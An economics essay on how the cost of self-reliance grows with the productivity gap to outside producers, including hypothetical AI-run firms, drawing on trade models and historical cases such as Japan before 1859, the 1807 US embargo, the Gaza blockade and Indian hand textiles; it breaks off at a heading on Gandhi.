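# How the cost of self-reliance grows with the productivity gap to outside producers

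## What self-reliance costs and why the gap matters

A community is self-reliant in an input when it makes that input itself even though outsiders would sell it for less. Economists call the extreme case, in which a community doesn't trade with outsiders, autarky. Governments have sought self-reliance in grain, coal, ships and computers, often for fear that a foreign supplier might cut them off. The policy has a cost because the people and land that grow expensive grain at home could earn more doing something else, and the community could then buy its grain and have money left over.

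How much a community gives up by being self-reliant depends on how much less outsiders charge, and advances in AI could make some outsiders' prices very low. Suppose that firms in which AI systems do and direct nearly all the work come to sell food, electricity and software for a small fraction of what organizations run and staffed by people would charge. Some people would want to keep the human-run producers going anyway, perhaps because they worry that humans will slowly lose influence over an economy that no longer needs their work (the "gradual disempowerment" argument). How much would that cost them, and would a hundredfold gap cost ten times as much as a tenfold one, or hardly more?

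We can use trade theory to measure the cost of self-reliance, because a human community beside AI-run producers is in much the same position as a less productive country beside a more productive one. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, ask how much American consumers would pay to stop a wall, or some other extreme policy, from shutting out all imports. That payment, as a share of income with trade, is the loss from autarky. Similarly, the loss from self-reliance in a single input is the share of income that people would give up to be allowed to buy that input outside.

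The productivity gap is how many times as much output outsiders get from an hour of work, or from a unit of other resources, as home producers do. The cost gap, g, is the hours of home work it takes to make a unit of the input, divided by the hours it takes to earn the money to buy that unit from outside. The home resource share, a, is the share of a self-reliant economy's work and other resources that goes into making the input. The import spending share, s, is the share of income that people spend on the input when they buy it at the outside price. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between the input and other things when its relative price changes. It is 1 if a 1% fall in the relative price leads people to use 1% more of the input relative to everything else, and close to zero for things people cannot do without.

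### Comparative advantage sets the cost gap

The productivity gap alone doesn't determine the cost of self-reliance. If AI-run farms get a hundred times more grain from an hour of work, it doesn't follow that home-grown grain costs a hundred times too much. An example with two goods is enough to show why.

Suppose the home community needs 10 hours of work to grow a unit of grain and 10 hours to provide a unit of care, such as looking after an elderly person for a day. Outsiders need 1 hour for each, so they are ten times more productive at both, which economists call an absolute advantage. Grain and care take outsiders the same amount of work, so they sell for the same price outside. The community can spend 10 hours growing a unit of grain, or spend 10 hours providing care and sell it to buy the grain. Either way the grain takes 10 hours of work, so g is 1. The community loses nothing by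 being self-reliant, even though its workers earn a tenth as much per hour as outsiders.

Now let the outsiders get better at grain alone, so that a unit takes them 0.1 hours while care still takes them 1. A unit of care now buys ten units of grain. The community provides that care with 10 hours of work, so each unit of grain costs it 1 hour through trade, against 10 hours in its own fields. Here g is 10, although the productivity gap in grain is 100. The community has a comparative advantage in care, meaning that it is less far behind in care than in grain, and this difference is what makes trade worth having. For a community small enough to take outside prices as given, and leaving aside transport costs, the rule is:

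g = (productivity gap in the input) ÷ (productivity gap in what the community sells)

In the example that is 100 ÷ 10.

The productivity gap in grain does not by itself determine how much the community loses by growing its own. Suppose that in a third round the outsiders learn to provide care in 0.01 hours. They are now a thousand times better at care, while their hundredfold lead in grain is unchanged. The community does best to sell grain and buy care, so it loses nothing by growing its own grain but would lose a lot by providing its own care.

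So if AI made outside producers a million times more productive at everything, every cost gap would stay at 1, but progress is unlikely to be that even. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who keeps the work that needs judgement and context, because the computing power needed for that work could read thousands of other scans instead. The essay also warns that comparative advantage implies both sides gain from trade, but not how they divide the gains. It cites a 2025 model by Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skills. This corresponds to the third round of the example, where cheap AI work in the community's own trade lowers what an hour of human work can buy, and so lowers g for everything else.

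The idea is about two centuries old. In *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter reprinted by Econlib, the economist David Ricardo supposed that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal needs less labour for both but still gains by buying its cloth from England. Ricardo assumed that the cloth exchanges for the wine, so England gets wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120 (a gap of 1.2), and Portugal gets cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90 (a gap of 1.125).

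Ricardo argued that comparative advantage governs trade between countries because owners hesitate to send their capital abroad and most people stay where they are. If capital and workers moved between England and Portugal as freely as between London and Yorkshire, absolute advantage would decide, and both wine and cloth would come from Portugal. This condition may not hold with AI. An AI-run firm could bid for land and electricity inside the community, and human-run farms would then have to match what that firm would pay.

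### The loss at an existing standard of use

Take a community that has always made the input itself. Call its total resources 1. It puts a into the input and 1 − a into everything else. If it bought the same amount of the input outside, that amount would cost it only a/g. Everything the community now gets by using all its resources would therefore cost 1 − a + a/g, and the rest of its income would be free for other things. That remainder is the loss from self-reliance:

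loss = a(1 − 1/g)

The formula holds if people need a fixed quantity of the input whatever its price, or if they use it in fixed proportion to other things (σ = 0). If a tenth of resources goes into the input, the loss is 9% of income at g = 10 and 9.9% at g = 100. The formula also fits Ricardo's England, which needs 220 men to make both goods for itself, 120 of them for wine. Trade saves the labour of 20 men, so the loss from making its own wine is 20/220, or about 9%.

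With most goods people have some choice, and they use more when the price falls. In the case σ = 1 they always spend the same share of their income on the input. A fall in its price by a factor of g then lowers the cost of living by a factor of g^a, and the loss becomes:

loss = 1 − g^(−a)

For other values of σ, the usual tool is a price index with a constant elasticity of substitution, the one that Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, place at the base of their survey of trade models. Set every price in the self-reliant economy to 1. Trade lowers the price of the input to 1/g and leaves the others alone. The index then gives the cost, at outside prices, of a standard of living that costs 1 at home, and the loss is whatever is left of 1:

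loss = 1 − [1 − a + a·g^(σ−1)]^(1/(1−σ))

Setting σ to 0 gives the first formula, and letting σ approach 1 gives the second. When a is 10%, the losses are as follows.

| Loss when a = 10% | g = 2 | g = 10 | g = 100 | g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 5% | 9% | 9.9% | 10% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6% | 13% | 17% | 18% |
| σ = 1 | 7% | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| σ = 2 | 9% | 47% | 91% | 99% |

In the top row, the loss barely grows after g = 10. Making the input (here, grain) ties up a tenth of the community's land and labour, and trade can release no more than that, even if outsiders give the grain away. At g = 10 trade already releases nine-tenths of those resources, so a further tenfold improvement outside can release only part of what remains. For any σ below 1 the loss has a similar ceiling, 1 − (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ)), which is 10% for σ = 0 and 19% for σ = 0.5. When σ is 1 or more, the loss can approach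 the whole of income. As the input gets cheaper, people who can buy it keep finding new uses for it that the self-reliant community misses.

Staple food probably belongs near the top of the table, because people can only eat so much. Software and computing may well belong near the bottom, because past price falls have led to so many new uses. So for a critical input, knowing σ matters at least as much as knowing how far ahead the AI-run producers are.

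The 91% in the bottom row means that the self-reliant community is 91% poorer than it would be if it bought the input from outsiders, who sell it at a hundredth of the home cost. Buying from them would make the community about eleven times richer. The figure doesn't measure a fall from its past income, since its fields and workers produce what they always did.

When σ is zero for several inputs at once, the losses from each add up. A community that put 10% of its resources into food, 5% into power and 5% into software (invented figures) would lose at most 20% of its income by producing all three itself, however cheap the outside supply became.

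A rise in outside productivity does not always widen g. *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson 2004) gives an example in which such a rise can either widen or narrow it. America has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker makes 2 units of good 1 or half a unit of good 2. A Chinese worker makes a twentieth of a unit of good 1 or a fifth of a unit of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, so σ is 1 and a is one half. Without trade, American real income is 0.5 per person on Samuelson's index. With trade, America makes only good 1 and China only good 2, the goods exchange one for one, and American income doubles to 1.0. America needs two workers to make a unit of good 2 but can buy one with half of a single worker's output of good 1, so g is 4. The formula gives a loss from self-reliance of 1 − 4^(−1/2), or 50%, which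 matches the difference between 1.0 and 0.5.

Suppose China becomes four times more productive in good 2, which America imports. The price of good 2 falls to a quarter of its previous level, g rises to 16, and American income with trade rises to 2.0. Income without trade would still be 0.5, so the loss from self-reliance is now 75%. Now suppose China instead improves in good 1, which America exports, from a twentieth of a unit per worker to four-fifths. Both countries are then four times better at good 1 than at good 2, so neither has a comparative advantage. Trade stops, and American income falls back to 0.5. Self-reliance no longer lowers American income, so its cost can be low because the country has lost its gains from trade.

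How much this second case matters in practice is disputed. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) simulated Chinese growth in a model with many countries, once with equal progress in every sector and once with faster catch-up in the sectors where China had been relatively weak. Contrary to Samuelson's conjecture, the large majority of countries gained more in the second scenario. But *The Evolution of Comparative Advantage* (Levchenko and Zhang, 2011) estimated that the median country would be 1.6% better off if every country had kept its comparative advantage from the 1960s while growing at the same average rate. For countries outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, the effect ranged from a loss of 4.6% to a gain of 41.9%. So convergence has reduced the gains from trade, modestly for most countries. AI systems that caught up with people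 in everything people sell would be a much more extreme case than those in either study.

### The loss once people have come to rely on imports

The analysis so far started from a, the share of resources that a self-reliant community puts into the input. Nobody can observe a in an economy that has long bought the input from outside. Statistics instead measure s, the share of income that people spend on importing it. A small s does not prove that replacing the imports would take few resources.

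Suppose people spend s of their income on the input and use it in fixed proportion to other things. If they had to make it at home, each unit would cost g times as much, and the bundle of goods that used to cost 1 would cost 1 − s + s·g. Their income would buy only a fraction of the old bundle, and the loss is:

loss = 1 − 1/(1 − s + s·g)

With s at 5%, the cost of self-reliance is 31% at g = 10 and 83% at g = 100. Unlike the figures in the first table, these show no sign of levelling off, even though σ is zero in both calculations and 5% sounds smaller than 10%.

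They also let the use of the input shrink along with everything else. A community that insisted on the full old quantity would need a share s·g of its resources to make it. At g = 10, that share is half, and the loss is 45% instead of 31%. At g = 20, the community would need all of its resources, and beyond that it could not make the full quantity.

The two results agree once both shares refer to the same economy. With fixed proportions, the conversion is:

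a = s·g/(1 − s + s·g)

An import spending share of 5% corresponds to a home resource share (a) of 34% at g = 10 and 84% at g = 100, and the losses, a(1 − 1/g), are again 31% and 83%. Conversely, a community with a at 10% would spend only 1.1% of its income on the input if it could buy it at g = 10, and 0.1% at g = 100. The community that spends 5% uses far more of the input than it could ever have spared the resources to make.

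These can easily be the same people a generation apart. Suppose a community with a = 10% starts buying from outsiders at g = 10. In the first year it buys about as much as it used to make, for a little over 1% of its income. Over the following decades it builds new industries and habits around the cheap supply, until it spends 5% of its income and buys roughly five times the old quantity. Staying self-reliant at the old level of use would have cost it 9% of its potential income. Returning to self-reliance while keeping the new uses costs 31%. The cost would again be about 9% if people could drop the new uses as easily as they picked them up, but factories and homes built around cheap power do not adjust that way.

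The elasticity of substitution also works in the opposite direction here. The general formula, starting from s, is:

loss = 1 − [1 − s + s·g^(1−σ)]^(1/(σ−1))

| Loss when s = 5% | g = 2 | g = 10 | g = 100 | g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 5% | 31% | 83% | 98% |
| σ = 0.5 | 4% | 19% | 52% | 84% |
| σ = 1 | 3% | 11% | 21% | 29% |
| σ = 2 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

A high σ makes the loss small in the second table, whereas it made the loss large in the first. In the first table, people who switch readily would have bought a lot of the cheap input, so they lose a great deal by never having had it. In the second, they already have the cheap input and still spend only 5% of their income on it, and they can replace it with something else. A small import bill is dangerous when σ is low. Similarly, Baqaee and Farhi found that the estimated gains from trade rose significantly when they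 allowed for realistic complementarities in production, meaning that firms need their inputs together and cannot easily swap one for another.

### A formula for whole economies

Trade economists more often ask what an entire country would lose by giving up trade altogether. Their standard answer comes from Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, who showed that a large family of trade models, with quite different accounts of firms and markets, all lead to the same expression:

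loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of spending on home goods, and ε is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly import volume responds to a change in the cost of importing.

One can derive the formula from the Armington model, the simplest in the family. Each country makes one distinct good, and buyers switch between home and foreign goods with a constant elasticity of substitution above 1. If imports become 1% more expensive, the cost of living rises by 1% times the share of spending that goes to imports. Buyers also shift towards home goods, and ε determines how far. Given ε, one can therefore use the size of the shift to infer how much more expensive imports have become relative to home goods. It follows that a 1% rise in λ means a fall in real income of 1/ε percent. Adding up these small steps until λ reaches 1, where people buy nothing from abroad, gives the formula.

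It is also a special case of the formula behind the second table. No amount of home work can produce the foreign country's distinct good, so g is unlimited and the formula becomes 1 − λ^(1/ε), where λ is 1 − s and ε is σ − 1. (In other models of the family, ε measures something else, such as how much productivity varies from one good to another.) The formula assumes that home goods are fairly good substitutes for foreign ones. If σ were 1 or below, the community would lose everything when g is unlimited.

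For the United States, λ is about 0.92, because about 8 cents of every dollar of spending go to imports. With ε at 5, the median of published estimates, the loss from autarky is 1 − 0.92^(1/5), or about 1.7% of income. The loss falls from 4.1% when ε is 2 to 0.7% when ε is 12.

A value of 5 is probably too high for this purpose. In *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) pointed out that countries often change tariffs in response to trade, which distorts the usual estimates. World Trade Organization rules generally oblige a country to charge all members the same tariff, so when it changes that tariff, its minor suppliers face a change that had nothing to do with them. The researchers compared these suppliers' exports with those of countries exempt from the tariff under separate trade agreements. They put the elasticity that matters for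 welfare at about 1, which makes the gains from trade five to six times larger than a value of 5 does. They also found that trade takes seven to ten years to respond fully to a tariff change, so a sudden cut-off would hurt more at first than later. In a follow-up, *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?*, Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues (2024) found that models with this slow adjustment imply larger gains than static models do for the same long-run response to tariffs.

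Using a single average elasticity can understate the loss from autarky. If two industries of equal size each have λ at 0.92, but one has a trade elasticity of 9.9 and the other 0.1, the average elasticity is 5 and the formula gives a loss of 1.7%. But the loss depends on 1/ε, which is about 0.1 in the first industry and 10 in the second. Averaging those gives a loss of about 34%, nearly all of it from the industry whose imports are hard to replace. *Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa 2012) makes this argument with estimates for 251 traded industries. It finds an average gain over autarky of 55.9% for the world's largest economies, against 16.5% from the aggregate formula. The industry-level calculation seems more relevant to questions about critical inputs, since a critical input is almost by definition one with a very low elasticity. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare likewise caution that demand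 for imports may be much less elastic close to autarky than at ordinary levels of trade, and they mention countries that have no oil or gas of their own.

Arkolakis and his co-authors treat a rise in outsiders' productivity as a "foreign shock", a change abroad that leaves the home country's workforce and its ability to supply its own market untouched. Such a shock affects home income only through λ. If cheap AI-run supply drew American spending abroad until λ fell from 0.92 to 0.5, the loss from autarky at ε = 5 would rise from 1.7% to 13%, and at λ = 0.1 it would be 37%. The loss would grow only because income with trade had risen, since income under autarky would stay the same. However, the formula doesn't predict λ. Arkolakis and his colleagues stress that models sharing the formula can still disagree about how far λ moves after a given shock, so knowing that outside supply is a hundred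 times cheaper isn't enough to calculate the loss.

The formula also holds ε constant all the way to autarky, which is doubtful for the reasons above. The assumption about home production looks even weaker for a community that has long depended on outsiders. It requires that farms, power stations and software firms could serve the whole home market as productively as before, even after losing most of their customers to imports. A community that stopped growing grain forty years ago and built on the fields would face a larger g than when it stopped.

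## Economies cut off from trade: Japan, the United States and Gaza

Almost every economy trades, so economists have had few chances to measure the cost of autarky, but three economies came close enough to study. Japan had shut out nearly all trade for more than 200 years when Western powers made it open its ports in 1859. The United States barred its own ships from sailing abroad for 14 months from December 1807. Israel and Egypt blockaded the Gaza Strip from 2007 to 2010. Japan's case helps economists estimate what people lose by never having had cheap imports, while the other two cover the losses from losing access to them.

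### Japan before and after 1859

From 1639 Japan's rulers admitted only a few Chinese junks and, by treaty, one Dutch ship a year. By the mid-1840s exports came to little more than a cent per person. An American naval squadron reached Tokyo harbour in 1853, Japan signed a treaty in 1858, and open trade began in July 1859. By 1866 Japan's tariffs averaged 2 to 3.5%. Western industry was far ahead of Japan's. New machines had cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters between the 1780s and 1840, while the Japanese still spun and wove by hand and made iron in small batches, much as Europeans had in the fifteenth century.

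Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with its ports open. Nobody has figures for Japanese consumption in those years. But records survive of prices before the opening and of trade after it, and these are enough to calculate an upper limit. People who trade consume what they produce, plus what they import, less what they export. At the prices of the closed economy, the gain in consumption is therefore:

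gain = p·T − p·(x − x′)

Here p is those prices, T is net imports (with exports counted as negative), x is what Japan produced without trade and x′ is what it would have produced with trade. The first term is positive if Japan exported goods that had been cheap at home, such as silk and tea, and imported goods that had been expensive. The second term accounts for changes in what people made. It can't be negative, because producers in competitive markets had already chosen the mix of goods that was worth most at the old prices. So p·T is the most that Japan could have gained.

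Bernhofen and Brown found old prices for about 52 goods, covering nearly all exports and 61% of imports, and estimated the rest. For T they used Japan's actual trade in 1868–75, scaled down a little for growth since the 1850s. The gain came to about 0.22 gold ryō (the currency of the time) per person. Income per person in the 1850s was somewhere between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō, so the limit could be anywhere from 5.4% to 9.1% of GDP. They settled on 8 to 9%. In a later summary of their research, *Gains from trade* (2017), they put the gain at about 7%. These percentages are shares of income without trade. A 9% gain is equivalent to losing a little over 8% of what Japan would have earned with trade.

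The economist J. Richard Huber had earlier estimated Japan's gain from trade at as much as 65%. Huber relied on the large changes in prices and on urban workers' wages, and the comparison ran into the late 1870s, when Japan was already importing Western techniques. Later research found that real wages had risen only modestly or had even fallen. Large price changes produce a large gain only if people trade a lot at the new prices, and Japan did not yet do so. By Bernhofen and Brown's measure, the gain rose from 0.05 ryō per person in 1868 to 0.32 in 1875, so their average covers years when Japan had only begun to rearrange its economy around trade.

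The estimate also leaves out whatever Japan gained by learning Western methods. Machinery made up 0.7% of imports in these years, and the government's main efforts to bring in foreign techniques came later. Bernhofen and Brown think such gains are probably much larger than those in the estimate. A country can learn to spin by machine and still make all its own cloth, so it can be self-reliant in goods without giving up these gains. Human-run producers competing with AI-run ones would find this harder, because if they copied the AI-run methods, they would no longer be human-run.

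### The American embargo of 1807–1809

Congress passed the embargo at President Jefferson's request, to protect American ships from seizure during the Napoleonic Wars and to pressure Britain. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808. Imports fell only from $85 million to $45 million, partly because ships already abroad could still bring goods home.

*The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2005) uses the change in prices to value the lost trade. Imported goods became about a third more expensive, and exported goods about 27% cheaper. At those prices, the imports of 1807 were worth $113 million and the exports and shipping services that had paid for them only $66 million, a gross loss to Americans of $47 million. Irwin deducted about $9 million for tariff revenue and funds from abroad, and about $5 million because producers and consumers could adapt. The remaining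 $33 million was 4.9% of national product, with a range of 4.2% to 5.5% depending on how easily Americans adapted. An earlier version of the paper (Irwin 2001) estimated about 8%, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than that range.

The loss was well below the 13% of national product that Americans had earned from exports and shipping. Some trade continued, and manufacturers around Philadelphia made more carpets, glass, soap and chemicals. It is less clear how far producers elsewhere replaced imports. One index of industrial output fell by 17% in 1808, but the entire fall was in industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding and flour milling. Output of cotton and wool cloth hardly changed. Nearly half of imports were goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which East Coast producers could not easily make, but people could drink less coffee for a year, for example, without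 disrupting much of the rest of the economy.

Esposito (2020), in *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky*, instead applied the formula for whole economies to the American embargo. The share of spending on domestic goods rose from 0.83 in 1807 to 0.91 in 1808. Esposito estimated the trade elasticity from sixteen years of American prices, sales and tariffs before the embargo, and got a central loss of 3.6% of real income, or 4.3% after allowing for tariff revenue and unbalanced trade. The full range is wide, from 2.83% to 8.14%, because the loss is very sensitive to the elasticity, which sixteen annual observations are too few to estimate precisely.

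Both estimates are for an incomplete cut-off from trade. Official figures for 1808 start in October 1807, before the embargo, so they overstate how much trade survived it. If the home share had reached 1, Esposito's central elasticity would imply a loss of about 7%.

### The blockade of Gaza

After the Islamist movement Hamas took control of Gaza, Israel declared it a hostile territory in September 2007 and restricted the movement of goods and people. Egypt also closed its crossing. Imports had made up about 36% of spending in Gaza in the first half of the decade. By 2009, imports other than energy had fallen by about three-quarters, and exports had dropped from $53 million a year to $0.6 million. Gaza could still get essentials such as electricity, most of its fuel, and some food and medical supplies.

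Etkes and Zimring (2014), in *When trade stops*, compared Gaza with the West Bank, the other Palestinian territory, which Israel did not blockade. Before 2007, prices and consumption had moved similarly in both places. During the blockade, tradable goods became more expensive in Gaza than in the West Bank, while other prices hardly diverged. The gap in tradable goods prices began to shrink once Israel eased the restrictions, so the blockade probably caused it.

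Etkes and Zimring used household surveys from 2006 and 2009 to calculate how much extra money a household in Gaza would need to be as well off as it would have been in the West Bank. It would need an extra 27% of its earlier spending if it had to buy exactly what it bought before, and 21 to 23% if it could switch to things whose prices rose less. Their lower limit, based on what people bought during the blockade, is 14%. Households that had spent more before the blockade lost more.

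Surveys of firms help explain why the loss was so large. Value added per worker fell by 20% on average, but by 36% in manufacturing and only 0.6% in services. Most of the decline happened within industries rather than through workers moving to less productive ones. Manufacturing also lost a third of its jobs. Even factories that competed with imports shrank, because they needed imported materials. In the usual account of trade, such factories expand when imports stop, as some did in Philadelphia. In an earlier version of this research, Zimring (2013) concluded that trade had determined what Gaza was able to produce, as well as which goods it chose to make.

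This is a problem for any calculation that assumes home productivity stays the same. If output per worker falls by 36%, each unit takes 56% more work, and the cost gap g also grows by 56%. Likewise, a human-run farm that relies on fertiliser and software from AI-run firms would seem cheaper to keep going than it would be without those supplies.

A three-week war in the winter of 2008–09 also disrupted Gaza's economy during the blockade, but it had no visible effect on prices, and Etkes and Zimring found no lasting effect on output. An unknown quantity of goods came in through tunnels from Egypt, so a complete cut-off would presumably have cost more. Investment fell by 80%, which helped households keep consuming in 2009 but reduced what Gaza could produce later.

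### Estimates for today's economies

For large modern economies, the estimates come from models. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare put the American loss from autarky at between 2% and 8% of GDP. The loss is 1.8% when the model treats the whole economy as one industry, 4.4% when it has many industries, and 8.3% when firms also buy inputs from one another, because losing imported parts makes American-made goods more expensive too. Imported parts also make Americans more dependent on foreigners than the usual import share of 8% suggests. The share is 11.4% when it includes the foreign content of American products.

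The choice of model matters just as much for other countries. *Dissecting Gains from Trade* (Kharel, 2018) applied six models to the same data on 34 economies and regions, and the average loss for 2006 ranged from 4% to 38%, depending on the model.

Ossa's industry-level estimate of the gain from trade is 55.9% of autarky income, which is equivalent to losing about 36% of income if trade ends. Dividing the economy less finely, into 28 traded industries instead of 251, lowers the gain to 35.2%, equivalent to a loss of 26%.

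Using a dynamic model, Boehm and colleagues found that trade raises US income by 28.3%, so losing it would mean a fall of 22%. A static model with the same long-run response to tariffs gives a gain of only 10.5%. The results differ because a tariff takes part of what buyers pay, leaving exporters with less revenue, and over the years some of them leave the market. An equal rise in shipping costs deters buyers just as much but drives out fewer exporters. Researchers who estimate the trade elasticity from tariffs alone can therefore conclude that imports are easier to replace than they are. Correcting for this in effect lowers the elasticity from about 1 to about 0.4.

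The table puts the estimates on a common footing, as a share of income (or, for Gaza, spending) with trade.

| Economy and method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Japan, early 1850s | at most about 8% |
| United States, 1808, from prices | 4–6% |
| United States, 1808, from the share of home goods | 3–8% |
| Gaza, 2009 | 14–27% |
| United States today, one industry | 1.8% |
| United States today, many industries and traded inputs | 8.3% |
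| United States today, dynamic model | 22% |
| Typical large economy, 252 industries | 36% |

The Gaza blockade is a rare chance to check the models. Etkes and Zimring calculated that the standard formula would have predicted a loss of at most 10.1%, below even the lower limit of their own estimate. Ossa's industry-level version would have predicted a loss of up to 24.3%, well within their range. They point out that the formulas compare economies that have had time to adjust, whereas the blockade was short, so the match could be partly luck. Still, this evidence makes me trust the industry-level models more, at least for a small economy whose factories run on imported materials.

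### Why a few inputs account for most of the loss

The loss from each industry in Ossa's model depends on 1/ε, so the industries whose imports are hardest to replace account for most of the total loss. The model also counts purchases by other industries, which gives an industry like steel far more weight than household spending alone would. Ossa found that a tenth of industries typically accounts for about 90% of the log gains from trade.

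The estimates are a less convincing guide to which inputs are critical. Lace, ribbons and similar trimmings have the lowest elasticity, but the method measures how readily buyers switch between one country's lace and another's, which is little evidence of whether they could do without lace. The margins of error for single industries can also be very wide. For tractors, the elasticity of substitution could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 25.

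Japan's gains were concentrated as well. Woollen cloth and muskets were only about a fifth of its imports, but they account for nearly two-thirds of the gain Bernhofen and Brown calculated. The Japanese kept no sheep, and their gunmaking had stagnated for two centuries. With no domestic prices to use, Bernhofen and Brown started from what the Dutch had charged when they imported a few thousand yards of wool a year, which was two and a half to almost five times the price in Canton. This probably exaggerates these goods' share of the gain, because few people would have paid such prices for the much larger quantities that arrived after 1859, and because the calculation counts the cost of all the silk and tea exports against other goods.

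A community that gave up only a few kinds of imports could therefore bear most of the cost of full autarky, if those imports were the hardest to replace.

### From these gaps to larger ones

None of these figures directly measures the cost of a tenfold or hundredfold gap. Under the embargo, the price of American imports rose by about 80% relative to exports, which corresponds to a g of only 1.8. If g had been 10, with imports at 12.5% of income, the loss from giving them up would have been 11% if σ were 2, 25% if σ were 1, and 53% if σ were 0. Evidence from a small gap can't establish which value of σ is right, because at a g of 1.8 the three losses differ by only a few percentage points.

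People also import more as the gap grows. Kharel estimates that the average loss from autarky rose by about 45% between 1995 and 2006, mostly because imports had become a larger part of spending. Depending on the model, the loss in 2006 was 60 to 100% higher than if trade costs had stayed at their 1995 level. The economies in these estimates already relied on imports. A community that never started buying from AI-run producers would be closer to Japan's position, but Japan's trade in 1868–75 doesn't show how much of a far cheaper supply it could have used.

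A country's losses early in a cut-off can be larger or smaller than its losses later. In the models by Boehm and colleagues, consumption stays below its eventual level until the country has built up new firms. But during a short cut-off people can also use up what they already have. American import prices barely rose until the autumn of 1808 because ships were still coming home, and firms in Gaza went on using machines they had already imported. Etkes and Zimring don't settle which effect is larger.

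Gaza's later history doesn't show whether the yearly cost of lost trade rose or fell. *Exports from Gaza undermined by the blockade*, a report by the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), describes an export ban that eased only slightly in 2010, mainly for cut flowers and strawberries. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated that the closure and military operations together cost Gaza $16.7 billion between 2007 and 2018, six times its 2018 GDP. That total doesn't separate the cost of lost trade from the cost of military operations, or show how either changed from year to year.

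Japan's loss of 8 to 9% looks modest beside Gaza's, but Japan had all the time it needed to adapt. It also had some 30 million people, against 1.35 million in Gaza, so it could make many more things for itself. The figure takes Japan's old methods as given, so it excludes whatever income the country lost because isolation had kept out most of two centuries of new techniques.

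## Hand-made cloth beside machine-made cloth in India

India's hand spinners began competing with machine-made yarn decades before Japan's did in 1859. They had lost most of their trade to machines long before any government tried to protect them. Hand weaving survived much better. Millions of Indians still weave by hand, although power looms in the same country make similar cloth with far less labour. This is probably the nearest precedent for human-run farms or software firms working beside AI-run ones.

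### How far machines pulled ahead in spinning

According to the most often cited figures, an Indian hand spinner needed 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, while an English worker needed 135 hours with an automatic mule, a machine that drew out and twisted hundreds of threads at once. Broadberry and Gupta's *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence* takes both numbers from a 1970 book by Harold Catling, a historian of the spinning mule.

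| Method | Hours per 100 lb of cotton | Indian hours ÷ English hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning, India, about 1780 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 | 25 |
| Mule with 100 spindles, 1790 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Power-assisted mule, 1795 | 300 | 167 |
| Roberts' automatic mule, 1825 | 135 | 370 |

The English figures are for the best machines of their day spinning "80s", a yarn so fine that a pound stretches about 38 miles. The Indian figure is only Catling's rough estimate. Broadberry and Gupta also used a survey by Francis Buchanan Hamilton, published in 1833, which found that a woman spinning full time could clean and spin two and a half pounds of cotton a month. That is about 100 hours a pound, or 10,000 hours for 100 pounds. But Buchanan Hamilton's spinners made coarser yarn, which takes less time with any equipment, so dividing 10,000 by 135 does not give the true gap.

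Prices suggest that the gap widened much less for ordinary yarn. The inflation-adjusted price of very fine English yarn fell to about a fifteenth of its late-1780s level by the early 1820s, which matches the fall in hours from 2,000 to 135. The price of the coarse yarn that dominated the trade fell only to about a quarter of its early-1780s level. The figure of 370 therefore applies to the finest work, and it leaves out the labour of building and powering the machines.

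### Why weavers outlasted spinners

The productivity gap in weaving was small at first. Around 1770 an Indian loom usually took two or three men and a Lancashire loom took one. Broadberry and Gupta assume that the looms produced the same amount of cloth, which would make Lancashire's weavers two to three times as productive. Nobody built a commercially successful power loom until 1822. Between the early 1780s and the early 1820s, the real price of calico, a plain cotton cloth, fell by a factor of about 3.5, and that of muslin by a little less than 3.

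Higher wages in Lancashire reduced its advantage further. In 1770 its cotton workers earned about six times as much as Indian ones, measured in silver, so the labour for British cloth cost 2.4 times as much as for Indian cloth, despite Lancashire's higher productivity. By 1820 Lancashire's wages were about five times India's, but it was about 16 times as productive in making cloth as a whole, so the labour for British cloth cost roughly a third as much as for Indian cloth.

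Under the cost gap rule, dividing Britain's 16-fold productivity advantage by its fivefold wage gap gives a cost gap of about three. British wages were high because Britain was also more productive in other things it sold. The 16 is uncertain, because Broadberry and Gupta inferred it from falling British export prices and assumed that Indian productivity did not change.

Indian producers also had cheaper raw cotton and no ocean freight to pay. British cloth made up 3.9% of the Indian market in the early 1830s, 35% in the late 1850s and 58% in 1880–81. These figures assume that Indians used two and a half pounds of cotton per person each year. Another estimate puts the British share at 10% in 1850, with a similar peak in the 1880s. By either estimate, Indian hand production for the home market began to fall only after about 1850, a generation after the automatic mule appeared.

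Low wages did not protect hand workers from the cotton mills that opened in India from the 1850s, because those mills paid Indian wages too. An Indian mill could be much less productive than a Lancashire mill and still undersell hand workers. AI-run firms that set up inside a human community would put its producers in the same position.

Mill yarn took customers from hand spinners, but it gave weavers a cheaper material, which helped them compete with finished cloth from the mills. Most hand weavers switched to it and still use it.

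### Gandhi's case for hand-spun cloth

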